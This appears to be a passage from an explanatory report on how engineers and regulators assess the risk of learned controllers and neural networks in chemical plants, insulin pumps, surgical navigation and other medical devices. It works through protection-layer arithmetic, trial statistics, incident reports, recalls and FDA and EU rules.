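Engineers can estimate the chance of failure because the parts are simple and many plants have used them for decades. A shutdown valve that has stuck open looks the same as a working one until someone tests it. If such hidden failures occur λ times a year and staff test the valve every T years, a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so the chance that the valve fails when needed is about

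λT / 2

If a safety system develops one hidden failure every 500 years on average and is tested every year, the chance that it will fail when needed is 1 in 1,000. This calculation covers worn or broken parts but not design mistakes, so the standards also prescribe how engineers must develop and check the system.

### A layer-of-protection calculation

To estimate how often a plant will have a serious accident, engineers multiply the rate of dangerous upsets by the chance that each layer of protection fails. Suppose a conventional controller causes 0.1 upsets a year that would burst a vessel if nothing intervened. The shutdown system fails 1 time in 1,000 and the relief valve 1 time in 100. The accident rate is then

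0.1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 10^−6 per year

If a learned controller causes one such upset a year, the rate rises to

1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 10^−5 per year

Whether this is acceptable depends on the company's limit for that kind of accident. If the limit is 10^−6, the engineers have to reduce the risk tenfold elsewhere. According to the formula for hidden failures, testing the shutdown system every five weeks instead of every year would achieve this in theory. If the new controller is steadier than the one it replaces, the same calculation gives a lower risk.

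The assessor needs far less evidence about this controller than about a driverless car. By the rule of three, three years of operation without a dangerous upset support the claim that the controller causes fewer than one a year, and several identical units running at the same time could accumulate those years sooner. But if the controller causes more than one dangerous upset a year, the standards instead set the shutdown system's limit in failures per hour.

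### How a learned controller can weaken the other layers

Multiplying the three numbers assumes that the layers fail independently. Engineers try to keep them independent by using separate sensors and valves, because a shared cause can disable a network and its safeguards together. A learned controller can undermine the assumption by running the process differently, even if it doesn't alter the protection system.

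Companies often buy better controllers so that they can run a plant closer to its limits. Suppose the pressure in a vessel varies around its target in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 bar, and the target is 4 bar below the shutdown point. The pressure would then be above the shutdown point about 0.003 percent of the time. A new controller halves the variation, so the engineers move the target to 2 bar below the shutdown point, which leaves that percentage unchanged. If a change in the raw material later restores the old variation, the pressure would be above the shutdown point 2.3 percent of the time, about 700 times as often.

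The calculation can account for upsets becoming more frequent when a plant runs near its limit, but it cannot treat the protection layers as independent if running there also makes the later ones less likely to work. Engineers size a relief valve for a stated worst case. If the controller has increased the flow of material through the vessel, an upset may produce gas faster than the valve can release it. A human operator also has less time to notice an upset that starts near the limit.

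Even a small share of such upsets can dominate the result. Suppose that in 1 of 100 upsets the pressure rises so fast that the shutdown valve closes too late. The relief valve is then the only protection left, and with one upset a year these cases alone cause

1 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 10^−4 accidents per year

That is ten times the rate the original calculation gave for all upsets combined. Testing the shutdown system more often wouldn't help, because the system works as designed but is too slow.

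Instability is another possible source of fast upsets. According to the National Academies, reinforcement learning can find highly effective controllers for complex systems, especially with neural networks, but relying on them may lead to unstable behaviour. Closed-loop proofs could rule out instability for a small controller, but only to the extent that their equations match the plant.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

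The best-documented learned controller in a chemical plant runs a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR when the project began and has belonged to ENEOS Materials since April 2022. Almost all the evidence about the controller comes from these companies and from Yokogawa, the automation company that sells it.

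Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control and advanced process control (APC) already ran much of ENEOS Materials' chemical plant, but they could not handle two of the valves on a column. Operators adjusted these valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report on a 2026 talk by ENEOS Materials that Yokogawa sponsored. The operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain or snow could disrupt this by suddenly changing the temperature.

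Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually prefers actions that earn more. Its algorithm is called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming. A laboratory experiment with the closely related basic version shows how it learns. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, used it to control the water level in the lowest of three connected tanks. Every two seconds, the program changed a valve's opening by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points. The target level was 30 percent, and the reward was

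R = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

so it was highest at the target and fell as the level moved away in either direction. After 30 trials of 200 steps each, the program settled the level in 82 seconds, compared with 208 for a PID controller.

The program did so only when it received four sets of measurements per step. With one set per step, the level never settled reliably within 5 percent of the target. The PID controller also ended up closer to the target on average, at 29.96 percent compared with 31.36 percent for the program. The reward did not take safety into account. The program learned to open the valve fully at the start because that filled the tank fastest, which is harmless with water.

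The algorithm estimates how good an action is with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are, rather than with a deep neural network. It therefore relies on its experience of states like the present one. It also limits how much its strategy changes at each update, which is partly why it needs few trials. A co-inventor told Hydrocarbon Processing that around 30 were enough to generate a control model (*Online Exclusive Technical Q&A*, 2022). Yokkaichi is therefore evidence about how to install a learned controller safely, but only indirect evidence about how deep networks behave in that role.

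The companies trained the controller on a simulator of the plant and then compared its decisions with past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered by hand the ones they accepted. The controller was allowed to control the valves directly only after this period. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the controller ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and made only products fit for sale. According to the talk, nobody had to take over manually during that time.

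The controller works within fixed rules. Staff at the plant say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that it keeps the level within 5 percent of the target. The existing alarms, emergency shutdown and interlocks (devices that block an action under unsafe conditions) stayed active. Operators can switch the controller off and return to conventional control. This resembles the Simplex architecture, except that people decide whether to switch.

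Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of use. It had coped with outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C, and it used 40 percent less steam than operators had needed to maintain the level by hand. By the 2026 talk, it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

Staff told Yokogawa that the controller's reliability was "100%", but the record supports a more modest figure. If there were no dangerous upsets in the first 35 days, or 840 hours, the 95 percent upper bound on their rate is 3/840 per hour, or about 31 a year. After four years without one, the bound falls to 0.75 a year. With the shutdown system and relief valve from the earlier example, that would mean at most 7.5 × 10^−6 accidents a year. This bound is useful, but most of the reduction comes from the shutdown system and relief valve, which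 don't use machine learning.

The bound depends on assumptions that outsiders can't fully check. "No problems related to the model" may not rule out that the shutdown system had to act. The accounts also differ on which version was running. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model kept running after maintenance work, but the later interview describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. If staff install the version they were developing at the time of the interview, then strictly speaking the count should restart.

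The fallback may also get weaker over time. If the controller is switched off, someone has to adjust the two valves by hand again, because conventional control never managed to do it. ENEOS Materials said in 2023 that the industry wanted such a system partly because experienced staff were retiring. After several years, few people on shift may have ever done the job by hand. Early on, operators phoned their colleagues to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Staff now present these moves as something to learn from. An assessor should also ask whether the plant's hazard analysis considered these moves.

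### A deep network at a Utah refinery

Deep neural networks control some industrial plants. In the trade magazine PTQ, Travis Legrande of the refiner Big West Oil and Mitchell McCloud of the software company Imubit (2025) describe a network that runs a debutaniser, a column that separates light gases from gasoline. The column, at Big West's refinery in Utah, was too small for its job and often flooded, which means that liquid built up inside it and spoiled the separation. Operators usually ran it cautiously to prevent flooding.

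Imubit first trained a deep neural network on the plant's records to imitate the process. It then used this imitation to train a controller in hundreds of thousands of simulations, including situations that had never occurred. The controller now adjusts the heat supplied at the bottom of the column and the temperature of the liquid returning at the top. Throughput rose by 2 percent. In Imubit's system, the network usually sends targets to the existing control system, within limits that engineers set, and operators can switch the network off. The article counts more than 90 applications of this kind of control in refining.

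The accuracy of a simulator trained on plant records depends on what those records cover. This column flooded so often that its records probably contained plenty of data on flooding. Most plants have very few records of upsets that could burst a vessel, because staff and shutdown systems prevent them. Near those conditions, the controller may be training on the simulator's extrapolations, so it is very important that the protection system is separate and acts on real measurements.

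Another controller at the same refinery let staff operate closer to a limit, as in the pressure example. This limit was on the flash point of diesel, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite. Operators had kept the flash point 5 to 10°F above the specification, and once it varied less, they reduced that margin by about 4 to 5°F. This was a sensible place to reduce a margin because the worst likely result was a batch that failed its quality specification. Reducing the margin on a pressure limit would need a new layer-of-protection calculation.

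Yokogawa has meanwhile applied its kernel method to a more dangerous process. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several of its controllers were jointly running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Acid gas usually contains hydrogen sulphide, which is highly poisonous. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gas, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. As at Yokkaichi, the companies trained the controllers on a simulator and kept the plant's existing safety functions.

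### Drift and bypasses

In December 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was one of the lead agencies for the guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The first of its four principles is that owners should understand the particular risks of AI in such equipment, according to CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025). These risks include process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes, according to the agencies' summary.

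Drift is a form of distribution shift. A plant changes as pipes get dirty, catalysts age and suppliers change, so a model that fitted it two years ago may no longer fit. In the pressure example, drift could bring back the old variation after the engineers had given up half the margin. This could happen without any equipment failing, and there might be no alarm until the first shutdown.

A bypass is dangerous because it removes a layer that the calculation counts on. Staff sometimes have to disable a shutdown function for maintenance, or because it keeps stopping the plant without need. Suppose it is off for 1 percent of the time, or less than four days a year. Its average chance of failing when needed is then

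0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

which is eleven times the original figure. A controller that keeps the process close to the shutdown point may cause more unnecessary stops, and so give staff more reason to disable the function. An attacker who reaches the protection system through the controller's data connections could disable it deliberately. Big West keeps the controller on site, isolated from the cloud system in which engineers train it, which closes one possible route.

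### A network inside the shutdown system

The case for learned controllers at Yokkaichi and in Utah depends on a conventional protection system. Someone might still want a network in the protection system itself, for instance to recognise a fire or a person near a machine in camera images. An error by the controller causes an upset that two more layers can stop, but an error by the shutdown network comes after the upset has started, when only the relief valve is left to stop it.

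Testing can support the lower levels on the IEC scale. By the rule of three, correct responses to 30 independent upsets support a failure rate below 1 in 10, which is enough for the numerical part of level 1. Level 2 takes 300 upsets and level 3 takes 3,000. A plant that has one upset every ten years would take 30,000 years to reach 3,000, so the engineers would have to simulate or stage them, and then show that they give the network the same inputs as real upsets.

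The error rates of current classifiers are roughly in this range. In *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications*, Doran (2022) writes that such networks pass 0.5 to 5 percent of faulty products as good, and concludes that they should advise people and not make decisions. A miss rate of 0.5 percent would fall within level 2 if it held for real upsets. But the standards also require evidence that the system was developed correctly, and Doran writes that nobody can currently guarantee the functional correctness that certification demands. As an example of underspecification, he trained a network twice on the same handwritten digits, and the two versions were about equally accurate but made different mistakes.

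ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. Yokkaichi is an example of the second. TR 5469 also notes that AI outside a safety function can affect it indirectly. A controller does this when it changes how often the plant needs to shut down.

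TR 5469 classifies AI inside a safety function by whether engineers can apply the existing safety standards to the technology. If they can't, they have to find other methods that give equivalent assurance, and for some technologies no such methods are known. An assessor can use this scheme to classify a deep network, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for the calculation. The certification company Nemko notes in *ISO/IEC TR 5469* that the report contains guidance, not requirements. Nemko describes a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a forthcoming successor.

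A company that wants to use a neural network for protection today can add it alongside the conventional system and let it trigger a shutdown but not prevent one. If the network misses an upset, the plant is no less safe than it would be without the network. The engineers should leave the network out of the layer-of-protection calculation, so that the calculated bound on risk doesn't depend on it. They still have to count its false alarms, because stopping and restarting a plant has its own dangers.

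## Neural networks in medical devices

Engineers can put fewer safeguards around a neural network in a medical device than around one in a chemical plant, where they can add shutdown systems and relief valves. Whether a network's mistake injures the patient often depends on a clinician noticing it, or on a few simple limits in the device's other software.

### Software that advises and devices that act

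The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices and publishes a list of those that use AI. The list had 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors* counts 1,164 radiology devices among the 1,524 authorised by the end of March, or 76 percent. Most of the radiology devices process or analyse images, for example to mark a possible tumour or to move an urgent scan to the top of a doctor's list. The FDA finds AI devices by searching its documents for AI-related terms, and it warns that its list is incomplete. The list also doesn't show how many copies of each device hospitals use.

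Medical devices differ in how far a person can check their output. A radiologist who uses a program to mark tumours can look at the same scan and disagree with it. An automated insulin pump delivers insulin without anyone checking each dose. Surgical navigation falls between the two, because the surgeon moves the instrument but may depend on the screen to know where its tip is inside the patient's head.

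Advisory software can come close to acting by itself if people rarely overrule it. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial in which software recommended insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The doctors adopted 98.9 percent of the recommendations. Most of the advice must have been good, because these patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4 percent of the time, compared with 73.6 percent when senior specialists chose the doses. But the acceptance rate doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a bad recommendation. Patients in another trial were more sceptical, accepting 78.7 percent of the meal doses from a calculator that adapted to them and 93.5 percent of those from an ordinary one.

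Software that filters what a clinician sees is also hard to overrule. Medtronic's implanted heart monitors use deep learning to suppress false alerts, and if the network wrongly suppresses a real alert, the doctor may never look at the recording. The FDA has received at least 16 reports that these monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic says it reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event and no harm to any patient.

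### The insulin loop

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. An automated insulin delivery system partly makes up for this with a sensor under the skin, a control algorithm and a pump. Every few minutes, the algorithm reads the glucose level and sets the rate at which the pump delivers insulin. The insulin lowers the glucose level, which the sensor then measures again.

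An artificial pancreas can endanger a patient by delivering too much insulin or too little. Too much can lower glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), which is called hypoglycaemia. *Design of a Modular Safety System for the Artificial Pancreas* identifies hypoglycaemia as the main safety concern because it can lead to coma or death if it is severe and prolonged. Too little insulin leaves glucose above 180 mg/dL, which damages blood vessels over the years. A complete lack of insulin is more urgent because the body starts to burn fat instead of glucose and produces acids called ketones, which can cause fatal ketoacidosis.

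Delays make the loop difficult to control. The sensor measures the fluid under the skin, which lags behind the blood, and insulin from a pump takes an hour or more to reach its full effect. Suppose a patient's glucose is 250 mg/dL, the target is 120, and one unit of insulin eventually lowers her level by 50. She needs 130/50 = 2.6 units. If the algorithm ignored the delay and gave the full 2.6 units at each of six readings, she would receive 15.6 units in half an hour, enough to kill her. It therefore has to subtract the insulin that is still at work:

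dose = (glucose − target) / sensitivity − active insulin

After the first 2.6 units, this gives no more insulin until the glucose level changes. The PID controllers common in chemical plants only react to such changes. According to *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, researchers have mostly preferred model-predictive control because it can compensate for the delays. It forecasts the glucose level and chooses the doses that keep the forecast closest to the target.

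An insulin pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. If it has given too much, it can only stop delivery while the patient eats sugar. Some experimental systems can also give glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

Stopping an insulin pump is a safe state only for a while. Pumps use fast-acting insulin and leave no long-acting reserve in the body, so ketoacidosis can develop within hours. A fallback should therefore, at a minimum, stop delivery when glucose is low or falling quickly, and otherwise return to the steady rate that the patient's doctor has set.

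Engineers can also cap the insulin dose, but a capped dose can still be dangerous. If the patient normally needs 1 unit an hour and the cap is 2, a controller stuck at the cap for eight hours overnight gives her 8 units too many. At 50 mg/dL per unit, that is enough to lower her glucose by 400 mg/dL. The cap gives the low-glucose stop time to work, but the stop depends on the same sensor as the controller. If that sensor reads too high, both can fail, so the patient may have to check her glucose with a finger-prick test.

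### A network that imitates a controller

Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia built a controller called the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas and published a randomised trial of it in 2024. They trained the network to imitate an existing model-predictive controller, using about 4.5 million simulated days of its operation. The network's output is correct if it matches the dose the original controller would have given, an exact standard that pedestrian detectors lack. Developers can therefore test the network on as many simulated patients as they like. They still have to show that the original controller is safe and that the simulated patients cover the situations real patients encounter.

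The trial was a crossover, so each of its 15 adult participants used both controllers, in random order, and served as their own comparison. Each session at a local hotel lasted about 20 hours, including an 18-hour experiment, with the same meals and activities both times. Rodrigues and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | Neural network | Original controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 86.1% | 87.3% |
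| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% |
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 130.0 | 132.3 |
| Computing time per dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in time in range was 0.63 percentage points, or about nine minutes a day. There were no adverse events. When both controllers ran in the background on identical inputs, their recommended rates differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour.

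That average suggests that ordinary doses match closely, but it can't rule out a rare large error. If the controller computes a dose every five minutes, fifteen 18-hour sessions contain 3,240 doses. If one dose were wrong by 100 units an hour, or about 8 units over five minutes, and all the others matched, the average would still be 0.031. Nothing suggests that this happened, but an assessor would also want to know the largest difference, and would ideally have a proof of its limit. Such a proof is practical for a controller with few inputs.

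Staff supervised the network's trial sessions. According to the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, all participants already used a commercial automated system. The researchers excluded anyone who in the previous year had suffered ketoacidosis, or a seizure or loss of consciousness from low glucose. These precautions are sensible for a first trial, but they exclude the people most likely to reveal a dangerous weakness. Kovatchev and his colleagues themselves called for external safety supervision of such networks. The university wrote that the system needed more research before patients could use it (University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024)).

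### How much harm fifteen people could miss

According to the registry entry, the trial was too small to test formally whether the network was at least as good as the original. It was even less able to detect rare injuries. If one in ten users would have a severe low in such a session, there would still be a 21 percent chance (0.9^15) that none of the 15 users had one. With no severe lows among 15 users, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate is 18 percent of users.

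The bound per hour looks no better. The hotel trial covered 15 people for 18 hours each, or 270 hours in total, so by the rule of three the rate of severe lows could have been as high as one every 90 hours, or 97 per user per year. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reported a rate of 1.82 per 100 patient-years for a commercial system, or one in 55 years of use. The hotel trial therefore can't rule out a rate about 5,000 times as high. The comparison rate is also uncertain. Researchers assigned 129 people to the commercial system for six months, or at most about 65 patient-years, so the rate probably reflects a single event.

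Showing that the network's rate of severe lows is no higher than 1.82 per 100 patient-years would take 165 patient-years without one. That is 11 years for 15 people but six days for 10,000 users. Premarket trials are therefore a poor way to measure this harm. A manufacturer that counts events properly after release could measure it quickly, but users would already be bearing the risk.

Later trials have been longer but not much larger. In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults used a related network called AIDANET for seven days, after a hotel stay, while staff monitored them remotely. The system was designed to work without users announcing meals, which most commercial systems still require. Time in range was 66.4 percent, compared with 63.3 percent in a week of usual care, and time below range rose from 0.9 to 1.6 percent,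 or by about ten minutes a day. With six people, chance could explain either change. No serious adverse events occurred in a combined 42 days of use, but the true rate could still be as high as about one every two weeks of use.

The same study did report that 99 percent of the network's commands differed by less than 0.032 units from those of the controller it imitates, and that the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. At one command every five minutes, the remaining 1 percent comes to about three commands a day. An at-home trial of AIDANET with 40 adults was due to finish in July 2026, according to Tundra Space, and researchers have planned another in children aged 6 to 13.

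Networks that do more than imitate are harder to assess. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, tested a network that detects meals from glucose readings and doses insulin for them. It detected 83.3 percent of meals, after 26 minutes on average, and 16.6 percent of its detections were false. At that rate, someone who eats three meals a day would get insulin for food she hasn't eaten roughly once every two days. The dose for a detected meal has to be small enough for her to tolerate when she hasn't eaten, which makes it less useful for real meals.

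In another trial in the review by Rodrigues and colleagues, the safeguard included a network that predicted low glucose and stopped the pump in advance. Both systems in that trial used this safeguard, so comparing them doesn't show how much the network contributed. The review covers seven trials and concludes that current evidence suggests AI-assisted insulin systems are safe. That conclusion is fair for common problems over days or weeks. For severe low glucose and ketoacidosis, the trials show mainly that nothing went badly wrong among a small number of supervised people.

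### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi is a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021, about three years after TruDi's launch, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. According to Acclarent, the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and computes the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. It isn't clear from that description whether the software uses a deep network. Acclarent has since said in court filings that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it.

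The public controversy began in February 2026 with Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Reuters went through the reports of malfunctions and injuries that the FDA collects, as well as court filings. Its findings differ a great deal in how firmly anyone has established them:

| Statement | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 7 malfunctions and 1 injury before the AI was added, at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since | Reports to the FDA | Unconfirmed |
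| At least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025 | Reports to the FDA | Unconfirmed, cause not determined |
| The AI contributed to two patients' strokes | Two lawsuits in Texas | Denied by Acclarent, cases pending when Reuters published |
| Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology | One of the lawsuits | Reuters could not verify it |
| No credible evidence links TruDi or its AI to any injury | Integra LifeSciences, the owner since 2024 | The company's position |

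Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. In one case, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. In the two stroke cases, the patients allegedly first suffered an injury to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the device.

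Reports about TruDi rose about ninefold, from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (a hundred in about four years). The reports don't include the number of operations, so they can't show whether the failure rate rose. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation didn't change. The FDA also warns that it sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and that the reports alone can't establish who or what was to blame. Some incidents may have gone unreported.

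It is also unclear whether the alleged errors came from the announced AI features. A navigation system calculates an instrument's position with or without machine learning, so a wrong position could come from the tracking hardware or a poor match between the patient's head and the scan. It could also come from the new software, if the update changed how the position was computed or displayed. To find the cause, investigators would need recordings from the operations and a way to replay them with the new functions switched off. US crash investigators had comparable recordings from Uber's car in Tempe. In the TruDi lawsuits, a court order keeps much of the supporting material from the public.

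Integra says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. This describes the reports correctly, but it is not evidence that the device is safe. An assessor with 100 unexplained reports and no count of operations can't put any useful limit on the risk.

TruDi is one of many devices in these records. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them (8 percent) mention software, algorithms or programming, and many of the others may have nothing to do with AI.

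### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls are firmer evidence than incident reports because a manufacturer or regulator has concluded that something needs correcting. The main study is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*. Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3 percent) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls, counting a recall once for each device it covered. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these.

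Seventy-nine recalls, or 43 percent, came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate reported for all devices authorised by the same route. This suggests that problems went unnoticed before release. However, part of the difference may arise because the AI list is growing fast and so contains many new devices. A device authorised in January 2024 had been on the market for less than a year when the researchers looked, so any recall it had was early. Of all the products, 96.6 percent had no recall in their first year.

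Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of authorisation. If 4 percent of validated devices were recalled, for instance, that would mean about 10 percent of the others were too. Validation here means a test on existing patient data or a prospective trial, as described in the FDA's public summaries. A device would count as unvalidated if its manufacturer tested it but didn't report the test.

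Recalls were even more strongly associated with the type of company. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but had 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch quickly. Another explanation is that large companies have more staff looking for defects and sell more units, and a device that hardly anyone uses is unlikely to be recalled. The number of recalls therefore partly reflects how closely people watch a product.

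*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026), a later study of 903 devices, also found that devices with missing information on clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Both studies use FDA records, so their samples probably overlap heavily. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers in the earlier study.

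Neither study estimates how often AI injures patients. A device can be recalled before it harms anyone, and many harmful errors never lead to a recall. The link between recalls and validation still gives assessors a reason to ask for a clinical test, particularly because a network can do worse in a hospital whose patients and equipment differ from those in its training data.

### Weighing remaining risk against benefit

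Medical device makers manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard that the FDA recognises. It requires them to identify hazards, estimate each risk, reduce it, and evaluate what remains. They should first try to make the design itself safer, then add protective measures such as alarms, and rely on warnings to the user only as a last resort. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so each manufacturer has to define its own criteria. A risk that still exceeds them after every practicable measure may be acceptable if the medical benefit outweighs it.

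A common way to estimate the probability of harm splits it into two factors:

P(harm) = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a dangerous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then injures someone. Suppose a controller gives a serious insulin overdose once in 10,000 days of use, and only 1 in 100 overdoses leads to a severe blood sugar low because the alarm or the low-glucose stop usually works. Severe lows from overdoses would then occur once in a million days, or 0.04 times per 100 patient-years, adding about 2 percent to the commercial system's rate of 1.82.

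There may be no way to justify a value of P1 for software. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, therefore requires that when manufacturers classify software by the harm it could do, they assume it will fail. The classification then depends on how severe the harm would be and whether something outside the software would prevent it. This avoids having to bound the network's failure rate by relying on external safeguards, as the Simplex architecture does for unverified controllers.

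A medical device's benefit can justify a risk that would be unacceptable in a car, because the patient who bears the risk also gets the treatment. The case is strong for automated insulin delivery, which could cause low blood sugar but has been shown to reduce it. In the trial that compared it with daily injections, it reduced the time below 70 mg/dL by 4.8 percentage points, or more than an hour a day, among people with better-controlled diabetes.

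This argument supports automation in general better than it supports a neural network. The Virginia network should be compared with the controller it imitates, and its clinical results were no better than that controller's. Its measured advantage was that it needs a sixth of the computing time, so it could run on a cheap pump. That is a benefit if it brings automated delivery to people who now have none. Someone whose pump already runs the original controller would gain little to justify even a small additional risk.

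### Similar devices and planned changes

Nearly all AI-enabled devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and usually doesn't have to test the new device on patients. The idea is that a product's long record of safe use is evidence that a similar product will be safe too.

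For a network, much depends on what counts as "similar". Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that makers cite earlier devices that had no AI-related capabilities. Such a device may have the same purpose as the network but none of its weaknesses. Its record shows how often the old method failed, but gives no information about reflections or unusual anatomy that mislead only the network. The background comparison in the Virginia trial was much better evidence of equivalence. Both controllers received identical inputs and the researchers measured how far their outputs differed, but few manufacturers have such an exact reference.

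Equivalence can also weaken when each new device is compared only with the previous one. If each of five successive devices misses 10 percent more cases than the one before, each increase may look acceptable, but the fifth device misses 61 percent more cases than the original.

Retraining is also a problem because each new version might need its own authorisation. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effect on risk. It can then release versions that follow the plan without submitting a new application. For example, a plan could let a company retrain a tumour detector on images from new scanners as long as the share of tumours it misses stays below a fixed limit.

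The test in such a plan has to remain reliable when it is used repeatedly. If it passes 5 percent of versions that are too dangerous, a company that tries ten such versions, with independent results, has about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95^10) that at least one passes. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts and require fresh test images each time so that the test data don't leak into development.

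The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans at the end of 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. As TechTarget notes, the recommendations are not binding. In January 2025 the agency also published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, from design to monitoring after release.

The FDA has lost many of its AI specialists. Five current and former agency scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main imaging and software unit were laid off or left after cuts began in early 2025. The unit's AI scientists had tested devices' models in varied clinical situations to try to make them fail. Two former employees said that the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled. A health department spokesman replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other device and continues to recruit.

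### The EU's AI Act and its postponement

The European Union's medical device regulations already require manufacturers to manage risk and monitor products after sale. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI-enabled medical devices. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the only likely exceptions are a narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves. The duties cover, among other things, the quality of training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The provider must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, but neither the Act nor ISO 14971 sets a numerical limit for it.

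These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Manufacturers therefore have another year to prepare, during which patients will not have the additional protection.

Besides a delay, industry associations wanted the AI requirements to apply only through the device regulations, so that manufacturers would have a single set of rules. The European Parliament proposed a change in that direction, but the final text made it only for machinery, not for medical devices (SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*). The rules for an industrial robot will therefore be organised differently from those for a surgical robot, even if their neural networks are similar.

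The Act also lets a provider specify in advance how a system may change after release. If the original assessment covers those changes, they don't count as a substantial modification and don't need a new assessment. Devices already on the market before August 2028 come under the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly after that date. A manufacturer who retrains an older device's network will then have to decide whether the retraining is a significant design change.

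## Watching driverless cars after release

A company that runs its own driverless cars can record what they do and change their software within weeks. It can therefore keep finding and reducing risks after release, when the cars meet conditions that nobody tested. The work has six steps:

1. Collect incidents from the cars' recordings, the police, passengers and the press.
2. Find the triggering condition.
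3. Restrict operation so that the cars avoid that condition for the time being.
4. Change the software.
5. Test the change before installing it in the fleet.
6. Check on the road that the behaviour has stopped.

Companies often have to restrict operation before they know what condition triggers a failure, because people are at risk while engineers look for it. Checking on the road tends to take longest, because a month without a failure is weak evidence when the situation comes up only about once a month.

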